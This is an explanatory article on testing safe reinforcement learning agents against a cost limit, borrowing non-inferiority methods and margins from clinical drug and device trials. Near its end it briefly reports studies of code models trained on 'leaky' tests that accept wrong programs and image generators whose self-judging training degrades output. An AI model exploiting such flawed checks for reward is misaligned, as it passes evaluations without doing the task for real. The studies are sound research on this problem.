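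Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms 30 times each on simulated robot tasks and tested each final policy in 30 trials. SAC and TD3 had the best median reward during training, but their final policies were among the less reliable. A good typical result is therefore weak evidence of consistent behaviour. However, the paper's measures of bad outcomes need a lot of data. The worst tenth of 30 runs is three runs, and in the paper's Atari analysis, which had only five runs per game, the worst fifth is a single run.

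Applied researchers still use these measures. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) measures both the spread across training runs and the worst results of trained policies. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the measures with others designed for epidemic control.

### Twenty seeds in CRAX

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* now teaches students the main lesson of these studies, that "a single lucky seed is not evidence," and recommends several seeds for every project. Faster simulators have also made larger samples practical on some tasks. But some researchers still call a policy safe after three training runs, as the November 2026 papers in the last section show.

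Tomilin and colleagues used the speed of CRAX to study how the number of seeds affects the uncertainty of results. They trained eight methods, including PPO, with 20 seeds on the easiest level of all eight tasks. For different numbers of seeds, they calculated a 95% confidence interval for the final result and expressed half its width as a percentage of the mean. Across tasks, methods, and both reward and cost, this percentage averaged about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

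Improvement was much slower beyond five seeds. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% on three harder tasks. With 20 seeds, it was still about 30% on the hardest tasks, because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful. If the spread between runs had stayed the same, doubling the number of seeds would have reduced the half-width by about a third.

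On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree more closely than the full set. A researcher could not have detected this from the three-seed interval, since its width is calculated from those same three runs. Small samples often look too consistent by chance. For normally distributed results, the standard deviation of three runs is less than a third of its true value in about one study out of ten.

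For a mean cost of 25, half-widths of 40% and 22% would be 10 and 5.5 units. More than half of the 60 CRAX costs examined in the last section were within one unit of the limit, so intervals this wide could not establish whether the true means are above or below it. Even the 5% half-width for the easiest tasks with ten seeds would be 1.25 units.

This conversion is only a rough guide, because the percentages mix costs with rewards and safe methods with PPO, which ignores costs. For methods that adjust their behaviour until the cost meets the limit, the cost may vary much less than the reward. Tomilin and colleagues found some support for this when they changed the settings of three such methods, as the cost stayed close to the limit under most settings while the reward changed a great deal. But there are exceptions, such as PPOLag's two very different costs on Point Push in the last section.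 Separate interval widths for each method's cost would show whether the cost does vary less.

A safety claim may need more than five seeds, even though the estimate improves slowly beyond that point, because the interval has to be narrower than the distance between the measured cost and the limit. A few seeds may be enough for a method with a mean cost of 10, whereas 20 may not be enough for one with a mean cost of 24.5.

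### From comparing rewards to testing a cost

Most of these studies compare the rewards of two methods, while a safety claim compares one method's cost with a fixed limit. The safety test is easier in one respect, because the limit has no sampling error. If a method's true cost is one standard deviation below the limit and its results are normally distributed, a one-sided t-test with five runs has about a 58% chance of showing that the cost is below the limit. With the same gap and five runs per method, the comparison of two methods detected the difference only 27% of the time.

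Methods often lose this advantage because they aim for the limit. In the pushing task from the last section, the standard deviation between runs was apparently 5 units. A method with a true cost one unit below the limit would be only 0.2 standard deviations from it, a smaller gap than any Colas and colleagues tested.

Skewed results are also more of a problem when an average is compared with a fixed limit. If two methods both fail occasionally, their failures distort both averages in the same direction and partly cancel out in the difference, which can't happen when one side is fixed. Colas and colleagues found a related effect in simulations. When they compared a normal distribution with a skewed, more variable one, the false positive rate rose to about 10%, even for t-tests and with large samples. For costs, the error tends to make a method look safer than it is, because a sample may contain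 no failed runs.

Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests because they reduce a result to "significant" or "not significant", which readers often misinterpret. This is a good argument when comparing rewards, where the size of the difference matters most. But a safety claim requires a yes-or-no decision whether or not researchers run a test. Researchers can meet much of the objection by reporting the confidence interval along with the test result.

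Performance profiles work well for costs. If τ is the cost limit, the profile gives the share of training runs whose cost is above it. Higher values of τ show how far above the limit those runs are. The optimality gap, from the same paper, can also be adapted to costs. For rewards, it is the average shortfall below a target, where scores above the target count as zero. For costs, it is the average excess above the limit, where runs below the limit count as zero, much like the normalised violation in the Safety Gym protocol.

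### How the interquartile mean can hide unsafe runs

The interquartile mean is much less suitable, because it discards the runs that matter most for safety. Suppose the cost limit is 25, and ten training runs of method A have mean costs of 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 19, 20, 22, 70 and 93. Method B has the same first eight costs, but its last two are 23 and 24. The calculation removes a quarter of the runs, or 2.5, from each end, so it drops two and gives the third half weight. Both methods therefore have an interquartile mean of 18.5, although two of method A's runs exceed the limit.

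| Summary of ten runs | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile mean | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Median | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Mean | 30.0 | 18.4 |
| Runs above the limit | 2 | 0 |
| Mean of the two worst runs | 81.5 | 23.5 |

The two methods have the same interquartile mean, which is well within the limit. This would still be true if method A's two worst runs had costs of 10,000. Method A's ordinary mean is above the limit, but the 95% t-interval for that mean runs from about 10 to 50, so the ten runs don't establish whether its expected cost is too high. However, two of the ten policies had mean costs far above the limit, which matters to anyone who plans to train and deploy a single policy.

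Pooling results from several tasks can hide even more. With eight tasks and ten seeds each, the interquartile mean ignores the 20 highest of the 80 costs. A method could therefore exceed the limit in every run on two tasks, and the size of those violations would not affect its score.

Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean for rewards because a few games with extreme scores can dominate the ordinary mean in a large benchmark, and trimming prevents this. Patterson and colleagues accept this use but object to trimming when the extreme results come from failures of the method itself, because it ignores the method's shortcomings. The objection is stronger for costs, because the usual safety claim is about expected cost and the interquartile mean estimates a different quantity. When costs have a long upper tail, the interquartile mean is usually lower than the mean.

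### Runs left out of the average

Excluding failed runs before calculating an average can have the same effect as trimming. Patterson and colleagues point out that animal researchers often exclude animals that perform poorly in a maze, because they know of genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable knowledge to justify excluding runs. If a researcher dropped the two worst runs of method A as failed training, the method's mean cost would fall from 30 to 17, which would move it from above the safety limit to below it.

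Exclusions can be hard to avoid when a measure depends on success. For example, the number of falls before a robot learns to walk is undefined for a robot that never learns. The results in *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) show how much this could matter. The method aims to reduce falls during training by letting a separate controller take over when a robot leaves a region defined as safe. On the four-legged Ant, all ten runs of the method reached a fixed threshold for success, while no run of the five competing methods did. A variant without the method's correction for the controller's interventions succeeded in two of ten runs.

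An average over successful runs would include ten runs of SafeExplorer, two of the variant and none of the competitors. The variant's two successful runs might also be unusually safe or unsafe, and a reader who saw only their average could not tell. Authors who use such an average should report how many runs they started, how many they excluded and why, and the costs of the excluded runs.

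## How do clinical trials show that a harm is acceptably small?

Small studies often miss real differences, as the experiments with repeated training runs showed. When a study comparing harms misses a difference, readers easily misread "no significant difference" as meaning that the new treatment is as safe as the old one.

A trial can find no significant difference between two drugs even when one may be much more harmful. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) guidance for drug companies, includes the SPORTIF V trial as an example. Patients with an irregular heartbeat took either a new blood thinner, ximelagatran, or the established one, warfarin. Strokes and clots elsewhere in the body were 1.39 times as frequent with ximelagatran, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.91 to 2.12. The interval includes 1, which would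 mean equal rates, so an ordinary test finds no significant difference. But it also includes 2, so ximelagatran may have doubled the rate.

### Too much harm as the hypothesis to reject

An ordinary test starts from the hypothesis that two treatments are equal, and weak data leave that hypothesis standing. A non-inferiority test starts from the hypothesis that the new treatment is worse by at least a margin δ. Weak data leave this hypothesis standing too, so a poor study now counts against the new treatment. If R is the rate of harmful events with the new treatment divided by the rate with the old one, the two hypotheses are

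H₀: R ≥ δ and H₁: R < δ.

A margin of 1.3, for example, allows any increase below 30%. Researchers reject H₀ if the whole 95% confidence interval for R lies below δ. Such an interval has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely below the true value of R, so a drug exactly at the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing. The earlier test of the Ant results allowed an error rate of 5%, twice as high.

The two kinds of test can disagree in either direction. With a margin of 1.3, four invented results would lead to these verdicts:

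| 95% interval for R | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 1.15 | No significant difference | Passed |
| 0.80 to 1.60 | No significant difference | Failed |
| 1.05 to 1.25 | Significantly worse | Passed |
| 1.05 to 1.50 | Significantly worse | Failed |

Ximelagatran's result belongs in the second row, where the data are largely inconclusive. A failed non-inferiority test therefore doesn't show that a drug is too harmful. In the third row, the new drug passes even though there is good evidence that it does more harm, because the excess is small enough. The FDA therefore warns against reading "non-inferior" as "equivalent".

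### M1 and M2

Most non-inferiority trials test a treatment's benefit. If an effective treatment exists for a life-threatening condition, doctors usually can't ethically give patients a placebo. Companies instead compare the new drug with the existing one, called the comparator, and have to infer that the new drug would have beaten a placebo. The FDA derives the margin for such a trial from M1, the entire effect that the comparator can be relied on to have, and M2, the largest loss of that effect that is clinically acceptable. M2 can never exceed M1.

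For ximelagatran, the FDA started from six trials of warfarin against placebo. The combined estimate of the event rate with warfarin was 0.361 times the placebo rate, with a 95% interval from 0.248 to 0.527. The FDA used the cautious end of that interval, 0.527, which implies that the event rate without warfarin is 1/0.527 = 1.898 times the rate with it. This ratio is called M1, and a drug with 1.898 times warfarin's event rate might be no better than placebo.

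The next step was to judge how much of warfarin's effect a new drug should keep, and the minimum was set at half. Because ratios multiply, halving the effect means taking the square root, which gives M2 = √1.898 = 1.378. The upper end of the SPORTIF V interval was 2.12, above both 1.378 and 1.898, so the trial failed to show even that ximelagatran was better than no treatment.

Tenecteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, was tested against a drug that reduced deaths by at least 22%. Tenecteplase had to keep at least half of that effect, so the margin for the ratio of its death rate to the other drug's was 1.14. The trial's 95% upper confidence bound on the ratio was 1.104, below the margin, and the FDA approved tenecteplase.

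M2 is unpopular with the industry because, unlike M1, it comes from judgement rather than data. In comments on the FDA's 2010 draft, the European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry (EFSPI) called the choice of M2 subjective and argued that excluding M1 should be enough, because that already shows that the drug works. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the FDA did not provide a new definition in the final version. The FDA reasons that if denying patients the comparator's benefit during a trial would be wrong, approving a drug that loses most of that benefit would usually be wrong too.

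A safety trial against placebo has no beneficial effect to preserve, so the margin does not depend on M1, and someone has to judge how much extra harm is acceptable. The 2016 guidance expressly excludes drug safety. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) includes it, and calls for a margin with a clinical justification, such as an acceptable increase in risk. It is meant to replace two older guidelines, from 2000 and 2005. Public consultation ended on 31 May 2026, and the EMA still lists the guideline as a draft.

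### Performance goals for medical devices

Some medical device trials have no comparison group. Every patient receives the new device, and researchers compare the complication rate with a number fixed in advance, called a performance goal. The performance goal is the closest clinical counterpart to a cost limit of 25. As in the earlier test of an agent's cost, the device passes if the whole confidence interval for its complication rate lies below the goal.

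Suppose a device trial has 200 patients and the goal is a complication rate below 10%. With 10 complications, the measured rate is 5% and the 95% interval extends to about 9%, so the device passes. With 15 complications, the measured rate is 7.5%, but the interval extends to about 12%, so the device fails. A rule based only on the point estimate would accept the device in both cases.

The test has no separate margin, so the goal must include any excess the regulator will accept. The lack of a comparison group also makes the result easier to distort. Healthier patients have fewer complications with any device, and doctors who overlook complications lower the recorded rate. In a randomised trial, these factors would normally affect both groups.

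### The 2008 rule for diabetes drugs

In 2008, the FDA applied non-inferiority to a harm, the cardiovascular risk of diabetes drugs. Until then, companies could win approval for a diabetes drug by showing that it lowered blood sugar, even though heart disease and strokes were the leading cause of death among patients. Bailey (2019), in *FDA guidance on cardiovascular risk of antidiabetic therapies*, traces the change to a series of safety concerns, culminating in findings about the drug rosiglitazone and a trial of intensive blood-sugar control.

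The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) recommended that companies compare the risk of major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, between patients on the new drug and a control group. Before applying for approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could still approve the drug, but the company would generally have to show in a further trial that it was below 1.3. If the upper end was below 1.3 before approval, a further trial was usually unnecessary.

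If the true ratio is 1, excluding 1.3 takes about five times as many events as excluding 1.8. The two stages let a company collect most of those events while the drug was on sale.

The FDA did not treat the upper end of the interval as sufficient. It said that a measured ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end were just under 1.8. Intervals for ratios are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the lower end would be about 1.5²/1.8 = 1.25. The drug would have passed on the upper end alone, even though the data pointed to an increase in risk of at least 25%.

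### SAVOR-TIMI 53

The FDA approved saxagliptin, which lowers blood sugar, in 2009. According to *Nonclinical and clinical pharmacology evidence for cardiovascular safety of saxagliptin*, the SAVOR-TIMI 53 trial followed as a condition of its sale. The investigators planned to enrol 12,000 patients and observe 1,040 cardiovascular events. The review *Gliptins and Cardiovascular Outcomes* describes how, ten months into recruitment, they realised they would see too few events and added patients who already had cardiovascular disease.

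Researchers randomly assigned 16,492 patients to saxagliptin or placebo and followed them for a median of 2.1 years. The trial's main report, *Saxagliptin and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, defines the main endpoint as cardiovascular death, heart attack or ischaemic stroke (a stroke caused by a blocked artery). In the saxagliptin group, 613 patients (7.3%) had such an event, compared with 609 (7.2%) in the placebo group, figures that *Renoprotective Effects of DPP-4 Inhibitors* repeats. The hazard ratio, which compares event rates over time, was 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 1.12. The interval's upper limit was well below 1.3, so saxagliptin met the stricter margin.

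But more patients on saxagliptin were hospitalized for heart failure, 3.5% against 2.8%. The hazard ratio was 1.27, with a confidence interval from 1.07 to 1.51. The interval extends above the margin of 1.3, so saxagliptin would have failed if that margin had applied to heart failure. It passed because the main endpoint did not include these hospitalizations.

Heart failure was one of several secondary endpoints, so chance is a more plausible explanation than the p-value of 0.007 suggests. The excess also faded within 10 to 11 months of the start of treatment, according to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*. However, a trial of a related drug, alogliptin, also passed on its main endpoint but had more patients go into hospital with heart failure on the drug (3.9%) than on placebo (3.3%). In April 2016, the FDA (2016) added warnings about heart failure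 to the labels of both drugs.

### Why the FDA withdrew the rule

In October 2018, the FDA asked a committee of outside experts whether its 2008 recommendations were still appropriate and how they had affected the assessment of new drugs (*Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2018). None of the large trials since 2008 had found an increased risk of ischaemic events, which are caused by blocked arteries, and some had found a reduction. Committee members wanted the FDA to require trials after approval only where earlier data suggested a risk, instead of for every drug. They also wanted data on cardiovascular harms other than ischaemic events.

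The FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance in March 2020 and replaced it with a draft, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). The draft replaces the margin for the risk ratio with minimum amounts of patient exposure to a drug before approval: 4,000 patient-years in late-stage trials, with at least 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two years. It also sets minimum numbers of patients who are older or have kidney or cardiovascular disease.

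This is cheaper, but a harm like the one in SAVOR-TIMI 53 could easily go unnoticed. At that trial's rates, about 67 patients would be admitted for heart failure in 4,000 patient-years on saxagliptin, compared with 53 in an equally large placebo group. The difference would have a standard deviation of about 11 from chance alone, so a study of this size would find a statistically significant excess only about a quarter of the time. The FDA can still ask for more data on a specific concern, but only if someone already suspects the harm.

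### Lenient margins

Passing the test rules out only harms larger than its margin. In SAVOR-TIMI 53, 7.2% of the placebo group had a main-endpoint event, so a ratio of 1.3 would have meant about 22 additional patients with an event per 1,000 over two years, and a ratio of 1.8 about 58. By comparison, the FDA considered seven extra heart-failure admissions per 1,000 serious enough for a warning. The trial's confidence interval for the main endpoint excluded increases above roughly nine patients per 1,000, so reporting the interval is far more informative than reporting only that the drug passed.

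The FDA acknowledges that it often accepts a margin that allows the loss of half of a comparator's effect, partly because a stricter margin would make trials impractically large. By contrast, under the EMA's draft, if no trial of feasible size could exclude a relevant difference, the company should admit this rather than choose a margin that it can achieve.

The agencies also differ on when a drug's other advantages, such as fewer side effects, can justify a wider margin. The FDA may allow a wider margin for such a drug. The EMA's draft rules this out at the planning stage if the advantage is only assumed, and asks companies to demonstrate it first. The EMA's position is safer, because the wider margin would remain even if the expected advantage never appeared.

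A company could also choose the margin after seeing the data, for instance to rescue a trial that had failed to show superiority. The EMA says this is rarely acceptable, and an entry in a public trial register makes it easier to detect. CONSORT (2025), the reporting rules for randomised trials, requires authors to state whether they planned to test for superiority, equivalence or non-inferiority. An additional checklist for non-inferiority trials dates from 2012, according to YHEC (2020), a health economics consultancy. ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement* lists it for use alongside the new rules.

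### Assay sensitivity

When two treatments give similar results, both may work or neither may. Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to detect a difference of a given size if there is one. Finding a difference shows that the trial could detect it, but researchers who find none need other evidence that the trial could have detected one.

For benefits, this evidence comes mainly from earlier trials of the comparator, and sometimes there isn't enough of it. Six large trials compared aspirin with placebo in patients who had survived a heart attack. Five favoured aspirin, but in the sixth and largest, the death rate was 12% higher with aspirin. The FDA's pooled estimate of the ratio of death rates, aspirin to placebo, was 0.86, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.08, so aspirin may not have prevented any deaths. A new drug that performed as well as aspirin might not prevent any either, and the FDA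 concluded that aspirin could not serve as the comparator in such a trial. Even consistent results from earlier trials can become outdated if patients now take other medicines as well.

The best safeguard is a third group on placebo, so that researchers can check within the trial that the comparator works. If a placebo would be unethical, the EMA's draft requires companies to compare the new trial with earlier ones, including their patients and how well the comparator performed in each.

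A safety trial can miss a harm that had no opportunity to appear. A six-month trial can't reveal damage that takes two years to develop, and a drug that harms only weak hearts will look safe in young, healthy patients. The FDA's 2008 recommendations addressed both problems by calling for high-risk patients and trials of two years or more. In SAVOR-TIMI 53, the investigators detected a rise in heart failure, which shows that patients took enough saxagliptin for at least one harm to appear. This makes it less likely that the investigators missed a large increase in heart attacks, although heart attacks might take longer to develop.

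### Careless conduct

Careless work can help a harmful drug pass a non-inferiority trial, because it hides differences between treatments. In an ordinary trial, this usually hurts the company, which hopes to find a difference.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a heart attack on placebo and 14% on a new drug. The ratio is 1.4, above a margin of 1.3. If 30% of the patients given the drug stop taking it immediately, and their risk falls to 10%, the rate in the whole drug group drops to 12.8%. The ratio is now 1.28, so a drug that is too harmful would probably pass a sufficiently large trial. Random errors in recording who had a heart attack also bring the two rates closer together.

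Researchers can't reliably repair this by leaving out the patients who stopped. Those patients may have stopped because the drug was harming them, so removing them has the same drawback as dropping failed training runs. The EMA's draft therefore recommends generally including all randomised patients in the analysis. But the FDA points out that this analysis, though cautious in an ordinary trial, isn't necessarily cautious in a non-inferiority trial.

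The main safeguard is to check during the trial that patients take the drug and attend their appointments. For patients who drop out anyway, the FDA suggests filling in the missing results on the assumption that the new drug is worse by the margin, so that missing data can't make a harmful drug look acceptable. In the diabetes trials, an independent committee also had to classify possible heart attacks and strokes without knowing which treatment the patient had received.

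### Gradual decline across successive comparators

Properly conducted trials can still lead to a bad result if each new drug becomes the comparator for the next, a problem called biocreep. Suppose drug B has 1.37 times warfarin's event rate, and drug C has 1.37 times drug B's. Each drug is within the 1.378 margin of its comparator. But drug C has 1.88 times warfarin's rate, almost exactly M1, so it might be hardly better than a placebo.

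Decline this fast is unlikely, because a drug so close to the margin rarely passes. Drugs with smaller losses pass more easily, and those losses also compound. If each of four successive drugs had an event rate 10% higher than the one before, the final rate would be 46% higher than the original drug's, and a direct comparison with the original would probably reveal the increase.

The safeguard is to use a strong comparator in every trial. Under the EMA's draft, the comparator in trials that compare risks should usually be the best available treatment, which need not be the newest. The FDA also wants the comparator's effect to be well defined, preferably by placebo-controlled trials, and drug B would have no such trials. A performance goal prevents this decline as long as the number stays the same. If regulators reset the goal using the latest devices' results, and add a new allowance each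 time, the accepted complication rate can rise just as it does with successive drugs.

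## How can a trained agent be tested against a limit?

Researchers can test an agent against a cost limit much as they test a medical device against a performance goal. They compare the limit with an upper confidence bound on the agent's average cost, instead of with the measured average. One variant of the test allows a stated excess over the limit, and another compares the agent with an existing one.

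### Strict, tolerated-excess and relative tests

For n training runs with mean cost x̄ and standard deviation s, the usual upper confidence bound is

U = x̄ + t · s/√n,

where t comes from Student's t distribution. For a 95% bound it is 1.83 with ten runs, 2.13 with five and 2.92 with three. The factor grows as runs become fewer because s is then itself uncertain. The formula assumes that results are roughly normal across runs.

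| Test | Hypothesis to reject | The agent passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Its expected cost is d or more | U < d |
| Tolerated excess | Its expected cost is d + δ or more | U < d + δ |
| Relative | Its expected cost exceeds a reference agent's by δ or more | The upper bound on the difference is below δ |

The strict test is appropriate whenever d is the largest acceptable cost, as most papers on safe reinforcement learning define it. An agent whose true cost is exactly at the limit passes this test 5% of the time, compared with half the time under the point-estimate rule.

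*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) gives an idea of how much a bound can matter, although it concerns accuracy rather than a safety limit. It examines models that return a decision with a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold, software acts on the decision without human review, and the threshold is supposed to keep accuracy in those cases at a promised level. When thresholds were chosen from measured accuracy alone, accuracy fell below that level in 147 of 190 evaluations. Learn then Test, a procedure that uses a statistical guarantee to choose the threshold, met the level in all 190. The gap would probably be smaller for one agent and one fixed limit, because the point-estimate method in the study could also search many thresholds for one that looked good enough. The guarantee also holds only under certain conditions, and on newly collected items the rules based on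 bounds missed the promised level in two of six cases.

The tolerated-excess test is suitable when d is a target and cost becomes unacceptable only at a higher level. For example, a warehouse operator might aim for at most 25 units of cost per trip but withdraw a robot only if its average reaches 30. The operator can then justify a margin of 5.

The relative test is suitable when a new agent will replace one already in use, or when nobody can justify a particular value of d. *Multiple testing* (2026) gives the standard form for outcomes where higher is better, and the signs reverse for costs. With D as the new agent's cost minus the reference agent's in each pair of runs, the new agent passes if D̄ + t · s_D/√n < δ. Pairing reduces the uncertainty only if the two runs in a pair share something that affects both costs, such as the same starting network. Otherwise, Welch's test is appropriate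 for comparing the two groups of runs.

FOCOPS and PPOLag had mean costs of 25.1 and 24.9 on the easiest Point Goal task in CRAX, which put them on either side of the limit. The usual rule would therefore pass only PPOLag, but a non-inferiority test could also pass FOCOPS, depending on the margin. If each method's cost had a standard deviation of 2 across ten runs, the upper bound on the difference would be 0.2 + 1.55 = 1.75 units. FOCOPS would count as non-inferior to PPOLag with a margin of 2, but not with a margin of 1. The 1.55-unit allowance for uncertainty is larger than the 1.16 units needed to compare ten runs of one method with a fixed limit, because PPOLag's cost is also uncertain.

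Passing the relative test does not show that an agent is within any limit. PPO, which ignores costs, averaged 100.4 on the same task, and an agent with a cost of 100 could easily be non-inferior to it. If each accepted agent becomes the next reference, costs can rise gradually, just as successive drugs can become gradually worse. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), which describes the same test for security tools, adds that a pass is a decision with a controlled error rate, not proof that the true difference is within the margin.

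### One result with ten, five and three runs

In one CRAX experiment, PPOLag had a mean cost of 23.8 on Point Goal with three seeds. Suppose the standard deviation across runs was 2.0, and studies with five and ten seeds had found the same mean and standard deviation. With five seeds, the upper bound would be 23.8 + 2.13 × 2.0/√5 = 25.71.

| Training runs | Upper bound | Verdict with d = 25, δ = 0 | Verdict with d = 25, δ = 1 |
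|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.96 | Pass | Pass |
| 5 | 25.71 | Fail | Pass |
| 3 | 27.17 | Fail | Fail |

The agent would pass the point-estimate rule in all three rows, but it passes the strict test only with ten runs. A margin of 1 raises the threshold to 26, which allows the agent to pass with five runs but not with three.

Neither failure in the δ = 0 column shows that the method is unsafe. With five runs, the corresponding lower bound is 21.9, so a true cost of 22 is as compatible with the data as one of 25.6. To show that a method exceeds the limit, researchers need a lower bound above 25. When the limit lies between the two bounds, the result is unresolved, and researchers need more training runs.

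With ten runs, the agent passes only narrowly. A standard deviation of 2.1 would have raised the bound to 25.02. Using the 2.5% error rate of drug trials instead would have raised it to 25.23. Researchers therefore have to fix both the error rate and the margin in advance.

The table also shows why researchers must choose δ before they see the results. Someone who has seen the bound of 25.71 knows that a margin of 0.8 would turn the failure into a pass, and that a margin of 2.2 would let even the study with three runs pass.

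### A fixed limit already contains the acceptable harm

Drug trials need a margin because a confidence interval always has some width. If a new drug is exactly as good as the old one, no trial can rule out that it is slightly worse, so with a margin of zero only a better drug could be expected to pass. This reason does not apply to an agent tested against a fixed limit, because its designers can train it to stay well below the limit, and a test with δ = 0 can then succeed.

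The limit is also a decision about acceptable harm. Whoever sets d at 25 instead of zero has accepted up to 25 units of cost per episode, just as a regulator who sets a performance goal of 10% has accepted some complications. A positive δ adds a second allowance for the same harm. In the example above, testing with d = 25 and δ = 1 is the same as a strict test with a limit of 26.

With ten runs and a standard deviation of 2, an agent whose true cost is 25.5 passes the strict test about 1% of the time and the test with δ = 1 about 18% of the time. A researcher who wants the margin therefore has to explain why a cost of nearly 26 is acceptable and why the limit was not set at 26. The warehouse operator can explain this, because 25 was a target and the operator would act only at 30. If a benchmark defines "safe" as a cost below 25, there is no comparable reason for a margin.

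### Where a margin should come from

The most direct way to choose a margin is to consider the harm that one unit of cost represents. Suppose a company has recorded one damaged pallet for every 2,000 units of cost, and its robots make 400 trips a day. A margin of 1 unit per trip allows 400 extra units a day, or one more damaged pallet every five days. Managers can decide whether that is acceptable, which they could not do if they knew only that the margin is 4% of the limit.

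Benchmarks rarely allow this calculation, because their cost units do not correspond to any harm outside the simulator and differ from task to task. In CRAX, the cost of a hazard zone in Point Goal rises as the robot gets closer to the centre, while Humanoid Velocity adds a fixed cost for every step above a speed limit. An episode lasts 200 steps in Reacher Reach and 2,000 in Point Push, yet the limit is 25 in both, so Reacher Reach allows ten times as much cost per step. A margin of 1 unit across all eight tasks would therefore allow a different amount of harm in each. Without a way to interpret the unit, δ = 0 is the only margin that needs no further justification.

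The performance of the current controller can also justify a margin. If the controller that a company uses today has an expected cost of 27, a new agent with a cost of 26 would still reduce harm, even though it misses a target of 25. But the figure of 27 is an estimate with its own uncertainty. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) explains that drug trials usually handle this by replacing the estimate of the old drug's effect with a more cautious value, which is further from the estimate when the earlier data are noisier. The FDA arrived at M1 for warfarin this way.

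The cautious value for the controller's present cost is a lower bound, so a noisier estimate of that cost makes the test stricter. With a standard error of 0.8, the 95% lower bound is about 25.7, which supports a margin of 0.7 over the target of 25, rather than 2. With a standard error of 1.5, the lower bound falls to 24.5 and supports no margin.

A regulator may also state a tolerance, for instance by publishing both a permitted level and a higher level at which it intervenes. Using the regulator's margin gives the developer one less opportunity to pick a convenient number. Such a tolerance applies only to the harm it was written for. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), a study of a detection model, compares its own margin with those in clinical trials, including a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia, which allowed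 an excess of 8 percentage points. The comparison shows that the procedure is standard, but not that a particular margin is right for a detection model, because the 8 points reflect a judgement about pneumonia and antibiotics.

### Margins that grow with the noise

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends declaring the margin before the experiment and basing it on something substantive, such as a service agreement, an energy budget or a known noise floor. The first two tie the margin to consequences. A noise floor is reasonable for some comparisons of performance. For example, if a network's speed varies by 5% from hour to hour, its users may never notice a permanent loss of 1%.

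Harm is different because it accumulates. Over a million episodes, an average excess of 1 unit per episode adds up to a million extra units, while the random variation between episodes largely cancels out. Noise from having few training runs is an even worse basis for a margin, because it depends on the study's budget rather than the agent's effects.

*Operon-S1* (2026), which tests a controller for biomedical AI agents, uses a margin of this kind. It compares the controller's benchmark scores with a baseline and sets the margin at

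δ = 2.8 σ/√R,

where σ measures the variation between repeated rounds and R is the number of rounds. The factor 2.8 normally belongs in power calculations, where it gives the difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting. The paper acknowledges this and uses it as a margin anyway. It withholds a verdict when there is only one round, but with two or more rounds, noisier or scarcer data lead to a wider margin.

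For the PPOLag example, the formula gives margins of 1.8 units with ten runs, 2.5 with five and 3.2 with three. The agent now passes in all three cases, including the one with an upper bound of 27.17. If the standard deviation were 10 instead of 2, the upper bound with three runs would be 40.7, but the margin would be 16.2 and the agent would still pass. Because the margin widens with the noise, it largely cancels the protection that a non-inferiority test gives against weak data.

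### Two published margins

Two studies from 2026 give examples of a fixed margin and a margin that noise could have widened. Both test performance, where higher scores are better, rather than a safety limit, but choosing a margin raises the same problems in both kinds of test.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied language models that learn to write code by reinforcement learning. A program earns reward if it passes a set of tests, but some test sets are "leaky", meaning that they accept wrong programs. Zhang trained one group of models with the original, leaky tests and another with stricter ones to see whether leaky tests reduce performance on 292 tasks not used in training. Each group had five seeds, and both used the same training tasks and amount of computation. Zhang fixed a margin of 1.5 percentage points before collecting any pilot data.

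The models trained with stricter tests did 0.20 points better, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75. Six ways of calculating the bound gave values from 0.70 to 1.07, all below the margin, so the choice of statistical method did not affect the verdict.

Fixing the margin early prevents anyone from adjusting it to fit the result, but it doesn't show that a loss of 1.5 points is small. That loss can be judged against the benefit of training. Both groups improved on their starting model by 2.3 to 2.9 points on one part of the unseen tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 on the other, or roughly 2 points overall. A loss of 1.5 points would cancel about three quarters of that gain. A margin that preserved half of the gain, as the FDA's M2 usually does, would be about 1 point. The main result would still pass with that margin, but the most cautious of the six bounds would be borderline.

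Zhang also repeated the experiment with other models. For one of them, Llama-3.2-1B, the results on one group of tasks fell outside the margin when analyzed alone, which Zhang attributes to wider intervals. With a fixed margin, noisier data should make the test harder to pass, as it did here.

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, used a formula instead of a fixed number. They trained image generators that can judge their own pictures, and found that training on this self-judgement alone made the pictures worse. Their remedy sends a small share of the pictures to an outside judge. They tested whether it was non-inferior to a comparator that has an outside judge score every picture. The margin was

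δ = max{ ½ (U_all − U_none), 2 SE },

where U_all is the benchmark score with every picture judged externally, U_none is the score with none, and SE is the bootstrap standard error of the original model's score. The first term preserves half of the comparator's effect, as in many drug trials. The second can only widen the margin, never narrow it.

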